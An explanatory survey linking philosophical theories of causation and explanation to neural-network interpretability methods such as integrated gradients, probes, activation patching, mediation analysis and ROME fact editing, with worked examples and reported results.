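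The theory is also not empty, because it conflicts with theories that require a physical process between cause and effect. It counts a gardener's failure to water a plant and the escort pilot's shot as causes, and those theories do not.

This is a good answer to the charge that the test assumes its own result, but it is less convincing if the theory is supposed to explain what causation is. Suppose the claim that the coin toss causes patients to take the drug means that an intervention on the coin toss would change who takes the drug. We then need to know what causes that change, and so on without end. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, argues that the theory is viciously circular as a definition of causation for this kind of reason, but that part of it survives as a theory of intervention, which helps to explain how people learn about causes by changing things.

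Woodward has defended his account in much the same spirit, as methodology. On this view, its purpose is to make causal claims clearer and easier to test by treating them as claims about the results of possible experiments, not to find out what causation ultimately consists of. A pair of equations shows how this helps. Leaving out noise, suppose that

Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X, so the pair "Y = 2X and Z = 7X" fits every observation that the original pair fits. But under the original pair, an intervention that raises Y by 1 raises Z by 3, while under the new pair it leaves Z unchanged. The two pairs therefore represent different causal claims, and an experiment that intervenes on Y would decide between them.

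Hume's question about what ties a cause to its effect remains unanswered. This may not matter much for the study of neural networks, since nobody doubts that the weights and the input determine the output. Researchers want to know which parts of a network make a difference and what they affect.

Nancy Cartwright objects that Woodward has mistaken one way of testing causal claims for their meaning. He replies that causal claims can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention, and that observations can support them too. She also objects that he gives one criterion priority over all the others, such as an unbroken physical process. He accepts this, but says she has no uncontroversial case where another criterion gives a better answer. The dispute partly depends on double prevention, where intuitions differ, so examples will probably not settle it.

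### Which event was the cause?

Woodward's definition concerns how X can affect Y in general. To decide whether a particular event was a cause, interventionists combine several interventions. Geneticists do this when one group of genes produces a trait and a second group would become active and produce it if the first failed. If they switch off only the first group, the trait remains. So they hold the second group inactive and then switch off the first, and the trait disappears.

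The computer scientist Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, turned this idea into a precise definition. Given a model and the actual values of its variables, X = x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X was x, and the outcome happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
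3. X contains nothing superfluous. (X may be several variables together, and no smaller selection of them may meet the first two conditions.)

The set W may be empty, so anything that the outcome simply depends on counts as a cause. The two earlier versions, which Halpern wrote with Pearl, also allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, so they needed a further condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause of the broken bottle. In this version, W can contain only facts about what happened. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whichever facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

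In the example network, let x be 1 and let the outcome be an output above 0. The backup c hides the effect of setting a to 0, but c was actually 0. Holding it there and setting a to 0 gives

d = 0, c = 0, y = 0 + 0 = 0

so a = 1 is a cause of the output. No choice of W makes b a cause. Unit d is a cause even when W is empty. The exact wording of the outcome matters, too. If the outcome is that y is *exactly* 1, then c = 0 is also a cause, because setting c to 1 would make the output 2.

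Lewis's theory also counted a as a cause, by way of a chain of dependence through d. Halpern's definition gets the same result without assuming that causation is transitive, but it depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a researcher leaves out c and d and writes

y = a + ReLU(x − a)

This equation gives the same outputs, but there is no longer a backup to hold fixed, so a is not a cause of the output being above 0. Similarly, if a model includes the two throws and the bottle but not which rock hits, Suzy and Billy have the same role. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examined a series of supposed counterexamples and found that each description fitted two different stories. Adding variables to show which story was meant gave the intuitive answer each time. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the quality of the definition's answers depend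 on the modeller's judgement about what to include.

The range of values a variable can take also matters. Dyrkolbotn returns to the case where Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could only have given half a dose or a whole one, Jane is part of the cause of his death, because he would have lived only if both women had given less. If Julie could also have given nothing, Jane is not part of the cause, because Julie could have saved him on her own. Jane does the same thing in both cases, and it is hard to see why Julie's unused options should affect whether Jane is part of the cause.

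The definition also counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, because if we hold fixed that the path was not clear and take away the boulder, the hiker fails to duck and dies. It is strange to imagine a blocked path without the boulder that blocked it, but the equations match those for unit a. The usual remedies are to add variables or to rule out situations that are too abnormal, but Halpern admits that these do not always seem satisfactory. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of this kind is the right one, and he hopes at most to show that it is useful.

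### What makes a cause an explanation

An explanation in the sense used by Geiger and colleagues has to show what would have happened under other conditions, so a list of the causes of one output is not enough. Woodward calls questions about such alternatives "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". On his view, we explain an outcome by deriving it from a causal generalisation and the particular circumstances. The same generalisation must also imply how the outcome would have differed in other circumstances.

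This resembles Hempel's model but avoids its counterexamples. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round, because making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow, for instance by tilting the ground, would not make the pole taller. Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. We can derive this from the true generalisation that men who take the pills do not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain it, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them either.

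The generalisation need not be a law of nature. The force of a stretched spring is given by Hooke's law:

F = −kX

where X is the distance it is stretched and k measures its stiffness. This holds for moderate stretching and fails when the spring breaks. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant under the interventions for which it continues to hold. In the example network, "the output equals the input" is invariant under changes to b but not under changes to d. Someone who knows only this generalisation can predict the network's normal behaviour, but not what happens when part of it is damaged.

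The more such questions an explanation answers, the deeper it is. According to Galileo's law, a falling body gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same figure near the ground, but it also implies that the gain would be a quarter as large twice as far from the Earth's centre. Unlike Galileo's law, Newton's shows that the fall depends on the Earth's mass and on distance from its centre.

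An explanation does not become deeper just by applying to more things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases with an "and". The combination covers more cases than either law, but it explains a gas's pressure no better than Boyle's law alone. Likewise, on Woodward's view, an explanation of a neural circuit in one species would not improve if biologists found the same circuit in other species.

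### The right level of detail

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that had learned to peck at anything red and at nothing else. When someone shows it a scarlet triangle, it pecks because the triangle is red but also, it seems, because the triangle is scarlet. Yablo argued that red is the better answer because it is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the pecking and nothing unnecessary. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson triangle. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon ignores green.

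Elliott Sober denies that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. He argues that, at worst, extra detail explains too much, and that lower-level processes are what produce the effect. For him, the particular carcinogens in cigarette smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. Lauren Ross replies that each carcinogen makes a difference in only some cases, while smoking makes a difference in most of them, which is why doctors tell people to stop smoking.

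Carl Craver thinks that good explanations of mechanisms need a lot of relevant detail. In his view, the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a sketch, because it included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecules responsible.

Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have used Woodward's own standard to argue against him. If depth means answering more questions about what would have been different, the most detailed description should always be the deepest. A list of every shade, each marked "pecks" or "does not peck", covers every question about shades that "red" does, and more precisely.

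Woodward's reply relies on screening off. Once we know whether a triangle is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Temperature and pressure screen off the details of a gas's molecules in much the same way. This justifies leaving out detail, but it does not show that detail makes an explanation worse, because the list of shades is just as accurate.

Michael Strevens gives a procedure for removing detail from a causal explanation. We start with premises describing all the physical influences on an event, then delete or weaken each one as long as those left still entail the event in a way that follows the causal process. To explain why a window broke, we can drop the exact shape of the rock and say roughly that something heavy hit the glass at speed. We could weaken this further to include sonic booms, which also break windows, but Strevens rules that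 out by requiring the remaining possibilities to be close to each other in terms of fundamental physics. Critics doubt that physics provides an objective measure of closeness, and point out that biologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies.

For a neural network, the complete print-out is the extreme case of detail. It corresponds to the list of shades, except that the list would never end. A proportional explanation is possible only if some simpler variable makes the individual activations nearly irrelevant to the behaviour in question, as redness does for the shades. Whether a network contains such a variable is a question about that network, and researchers can test it by intervening. (Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test.)

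### Explanations without causes

Some explanations do not seem to mention causes. In Marc Lange's example, a mother cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. No change to the strawberries or the children's behaviour would help as long as the numbers stay the same.

The bridges of Königsberg are a harder case. The city had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and in 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Such a walk is impossible if more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The city could have made the walk possible by building another bridge, so the explanation does answer questions about what would have been different. But the connection between the layout and the walk is mathematical. No experiment is needed to establish it, and no physical process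 produces it. Woodward therefore treats the connection as non-causal.

Strevens thinks this kind of explanation is causal after all, and that the mathematics only represents how the layout of the bridges limits the paths a walker can take. This is plausible for the bridges but less so for the strawberries, since the indivisibility of 23 does not seem to depend on how any structure influences a process.

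Philosophers disagree in a similar way about explanations that describe what a brain computes without describing its cells. Michael Rescorla has argued that, on Woodward's account, such an explanation is causal if it correctly describes how the output would change under interventions on the input. Mazviita Chirimuuta considers some of these explanations closer to non-causal ones. Explanations of artificial networks include clear examples of both kinds. The example network's output can be explained causally by citing unit d, while the explanation of why extra layers add nothing without nonlinear units is algebraic and non-causal.

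## Attribution maps and probes in neural networks

An interventionist investigates what caused a network's output by changing something and running the network again. The first widely used explanations of deep networks, from about 2013 to 2021, mostly came from quicker methods. Researchers either mapped which parts of the input mattered or trained a second model to read information out of the activations. Both methods are still in use in 2026, though experiments have narrowed what researchers can conclude from them.

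### Gradients and integrated gradients

An attribution method gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its contribution to the output. For images, the numbers form a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels contribute more. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues computed these numbers from the gradient of a network's score for a class, such as "bird", with respect to each pixel. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter, with the network's weights held fixed.

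The effect of a tiny change can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 when x is 0, rises to 1 when x reaches 1, and stays there. If x is 2, the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 without x. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

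IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i is the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

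Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. Another method, based on Shapley values from economics, gives each input 1/2. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in output. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. On a counterfactual theory, though, the output depends on both inputs, since setting either to 0 would make it 0, yet integrated gradients give x₂ no credit.

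Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with a set of axioms, and argued that it is the only method that satisfies them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim. It gives four other sets of axioms, each satisfied by integrated gradients and no other method within a certain class.

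One of the original axioms, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. This is reasonable if the question is how the output responds to the input, but it means the attributions contain no information about what inside the network produced the output. The example network copies x to y, so for x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the attribution of x is 1. A network with a single connection from x to y gets the same attribution, although it has nothing corresponding to a or the backup c.

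### Maps that survive randomisation

Saliency maps often look convincing because their bright pixels fall on the object, such as a bird, rather than the background. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step, they compared the map with the original. In another test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should differ in both comparisons.

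Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. So did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, failed in the same way.

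With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many steps, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", lost all correlation with the original signs almost at once. The outline remained because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image shows through even when the gradients are noise.

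Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its pictures looked much like some of the saliency maps, although it uses no neural network. People therefore can't judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, finds that they change when the weights do, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". That conclusion goes further than the check supports, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

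### What attributions cannot settle

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants by their savings, x, with a baseline of 0, and an applicant has savings of 2. In network A, the score is x/2. In network B, the score rises to 2 as savings reach 1, then falls as 3 − x. Both networks give this applicant a score of 1 and a baseline applicant a score of 0, so any complete attribution method must attribute 1 to savings in both. But saving a little more would raise the applicant's score in A and lower it in B.

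Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. "Linear" means roughly that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem shows that for any attribution to a feature, and any response of the output to small changes in that feature, there is a network that has both. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Someone who relies on attributions alone to answer such questions has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

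As a practical example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and comparing the attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

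*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual ones.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model many times. This is an intervention on the input, and it directly tests what people were using attributions to infer.

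### The attention debate

Attention weights show how much of each word's information a network takes in, so they seem to explain its output without extra calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that ignored "waste" and favoured "was" but left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They concluded that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one was misleading.

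They also ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one by gradient and one by how much the output changed when they left the word out. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.30 for a set of film reviews, and between 0.05 and 0.14 for posts about hockey and baseball.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but rejected the argument from alternative weights. In their view, attention provides *an* explanation, and the existence of others does not refute it. Jain and Wallace had also detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them.

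Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On hospital notes about diabetes, the network scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the original weights and 0.50 with weights trained to differ from the originals. But on notes about anaemia, the altered weights did as well as the original ones. Attention was hardly needed for two sets of news texts, since a network with equal weights did almost as well.

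Theories of preemption support Wiegreffe and Pinter on the main point. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin had not fired, but her shot still killed him. Similarly, the actual weights may have played a part in producing the output even though other weights would have led to the same one. The weak agreement between attention weights and the effects of leaving words out is more damaging, because many people read attention maps as showing which words made a difference.

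Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained networks and found that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is but is not a fail-safe guide. Rankings by gradient sometimes did better. People still offer attention as an explanation, sometimes with a causal test added. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, and checks its attention weights by deleting the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

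### Training a probe

Attribution maps and attention weights point to parts of the input. Probes were meant to show what information a network holds inside. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences whose words already carry labels such as "noun" and "verb", and records the activation vector h for each word at some layer. The language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a small model to predict the label from h. A linear probe computes

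probabilities of the labels = softmax(Wh + v)

where training sets the numbers in W and v. The last step is to measure its accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training. High accuracy shows that the label correlates with some weighted sum of the activations.

The probe may deserve some of the credit, because it learns too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for example, might always count as an adverb, and trained probes to predict those labels. Nothing in the language could help, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. For ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

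| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from it.

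Control tasks remain a standard precaution, and Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 review. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes outperform it.

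Another control is to probe an untrained network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on the language model BERT with random weights could still predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive. This is possible because even a network with random weights passes on some information about the words.

### Information that the network does not use

If a probe is selective and the network has been trained, the information the probe finds is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. They tested whether a probe could tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would be right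 half the time. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier program had learned from other text. When the networks started from random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

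Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, though it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, but less well in networks with fewer units.

In the example network, a probe that reads unit b predicts the input x and the output y with 100% accuracy, yet no equation uses b. Selectivity can't distinguish a from b, because a probe on either unit can learn any labelling of the two inputs, so both have a selectivity of 100 − 100 = 0. Probes also miss the backup unit c, because it is always 0 in normal runs. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the philosophers' word "epiphenomenal" for information like that in b, which has causes but no effect on the output.

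### Removing what a probe can read

If a network uses some information, removing it should make the network perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT's last layer in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%, because its input included the word it had to predict.

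| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |

The probe could find the ends of phrases quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 45 parts of speech ruined the predictions and did far more damage than random removal. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property.

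The last row is less informative because removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive as removing the 738 for grammatical relations. The first row is also limited, since BERT may have used the ends of phrases in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one. Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it.

Many researchers use a quicker version of the test and delete only the one direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a layer holds the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second, so the researcher hasn't removed the information. The network's accuracy collapses if it used the first copy and stays the same if it used the second.

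Jiang found this in practice with small networks that kept track of brackets or counted whether a string had an odd number of ones. After the deletion, a new probe was as accurate as the old one, for example 98.8% against 98.7%. When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe worked, as Elazar and colleagues had done, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, against less than 3% for random directions. So in these models the information that probes could read was also information that the models needed. (The method would miss information that only a nonlinear probe could read.)

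### Reading and steering in 2026

Researchers can also use steering, in which they add a direction, often taken from a probe, to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's levels to explain why taking the direction from a probe is risky. If activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, that is only an association, and something represented in an earlier layer may be a confounder. Only an intervention on the activations can show that changing them changes the rate of refusal.

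A small calculation shows how the two directions can differ. Let s be 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false, let n be noise unrelated to truth, and suppose that two units have the activations

h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n

The best probe computes h₁ − h₂ = s and is always right. It uses h₂ only to cancel the noise, and the difference between true and false sentences lies entirely in h₁. Steering along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂, so it also changes a unit that has nothing to do with truth.

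*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests a range of directions, from one that corrects for such correlations to the plain difference between the averages. In three families of language models, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it. The gap was smaller when the concept was whether the model knows an answer than when it was truthfulness or sentiment.

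In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truth on Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few recurring directions. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

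Probes can still help to find causes, since the shared features did far better than random ones. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a way to improve probes by measuring which directions in a layer most affect later layers and restricting the probe to those. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. The restricted probes detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary ones, so a small part of what ordinary probes detect lies in directions that have little effect on later layers.

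Sometimes a property that can be read from a model's activations can also be steered reliably. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that the language of a text is easy to read from a model's activations, and that adding a language direction reliably switches the language in which the model writes. Steering worked across several model families, sizes and language pairs, although the best layer varied. Removing the direction often disrupted the output language but did not completely erase information about language, so the models probably also represent language in other ways.

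## Intervening on the parts of a network

Probing and steering deal with directions in a layer's activations. From 2020, researchers also intervened on individual heads, neurons and layers, asking how the output would have changed if a given component had produced something else.

A researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence, changing one activation the second time, and attribute the whole difference in output to that change, whereas a doctor cannot both give and withhold a treatment from the same patient at the same time.

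### Activation patching

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two sentences about landmarks:

1. **Original run.** The researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in" and records how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
2. **Alternative run.** The researcher gives it "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations.
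3. **Swap.** The model runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. **Measure.** The researcher checks how far the answer has moved towards "Paris".

Researchers usually measure the effect as a difference between logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is −4 in the original run, 4 in the alternative run and 2 after the patch. The patch has moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%. Researchers repeat this for many layers, tokens and sentence pairs.

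*PatchLens* concludes from such a test that if the answer shifts, the activation was enough to produce the new behaviour in that sentence, and that if it does not, the relevant information was elsewhere. The example network shows that the second conclusion is unsafe. Copying a = 1 from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0 gives d = 1 and c = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Copying a = 0 in the opposite direction leaves the output at 1, because c makes up for the loss. The same unit scores 100% or 0% depending on which run receives the patch, so it is worth patching in both directions.

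### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched pair of sentences, but something has to take the place of the missing activation. With unit d of the example network, and inputs of 0 and 1 equally common, the choices give:

| Replacement for d | Output when x = 1 | Output when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
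| Random sample | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Zero ablation assumes that zero means "absent". Wang, Variengien and colleagues object in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mueller notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that researchers generally consider it unprincipled unless zero is a unit's default value. Philosophers face the same question about defaults in the example of the hiker and the boulder.

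Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a set of reference inputs and removes what varies, so the choice of reference inputs determines what it removes. The mean may also be a value that the component never produces, like the 1/2 in the table.

Resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly chosen input, so the value is always one the component produces on some input. But it may not fit with the other activations in the run, which still come from the original input. Each method also tests a different contrast. For example, setting d to zero when x is 0 changes nothing, even though the output depends on d.

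### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, a method used in medicine that Judea Pearl and others developed. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable that carries part of the drug's effect. Causal mediation analysis separates that part from the rest.

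In the example network, let the input x play the role of the drug and unit a the role of the aspirin. Write a(x) for the value a normally takes, and y(x, a) for the output when the researcher sets both. The effects of changing x from 0 to 1 are:

- Total effect: y(1, a(1)) − y(0, a(0))
- Natural direct effect: y(1, a(0)) − y(0, a(0))
- Natural indirect effect: y(0, a(1)) − y(0, a(0))

The direct effect changes the input but keeps the mediator at its old value. The indirect effect keeps the old input but gives the mediator its new value, which is what activation patching does. Since a(0) = 0 and a(1) = 1, the equations of the example network give

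- Total: 1 − 0 = 1
- Direct: with x = 1 and a = 0, d = 0 and c = 1, so y = 1 and the effect is 1
- Indirect: with x = 0 and a = 1, d = 1 and c = 0, so y = 1 and the effect is 1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, twice the total. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves y(1, a(1)) − y(1, a(0)), which is the effect of changing a when x is already 1. The two effects add up to the total only if this difference equals the indirect effect, which is the effect of changing a when x is still 0. Here the difference is 0 and the indirect effect is 1. For these values the output is the larger of x and a, so whichever changes first produces the full effect and changing the other adds nothing.

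In a linear network, the effects of the parts always sum to the total effect, because the effect of one variable never depends on the value of another. Such dependence can occur in a nonlinear network, so a component's indirect effect is not its share of the behaviour, and the effects of several components may add up to much more or much less than their joint effect.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. They gave sentences such as "The nurse said that" to versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In one example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, here 13.1/0.14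 − 1, or about 93.

Some of that effect is unrelated to bias. If the model had given "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse", the ratio would have started at 1 and the total effect would still have been about 12, because "he" is the pronoun that fits "man".

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured each head's indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads together had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. The heads' effects were also nearly additive, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3% across the models.

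Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, on 2,873 sentences about professions, changing neurons one at a time produced indirect effects that summed to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Adding up the separate effects would have missed more than 96% of the combined effect.

### Locating and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching to ask where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, also needs three runs. In the first, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer answers correctly. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries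 information that the noise had destroyed.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the most effective single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the contributions of the feedforward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

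They tested this by changing weights. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in a feedforward block as a memory that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value Wk, standing for what the model recalls about it. To make the key k* produce a new value v*, in the simplest case where keys are uncorrelated, one adds a correction:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. A key at right angles to k* still gives its old value, so other memories survive. (The full method also adjusts for correlations between keys.)

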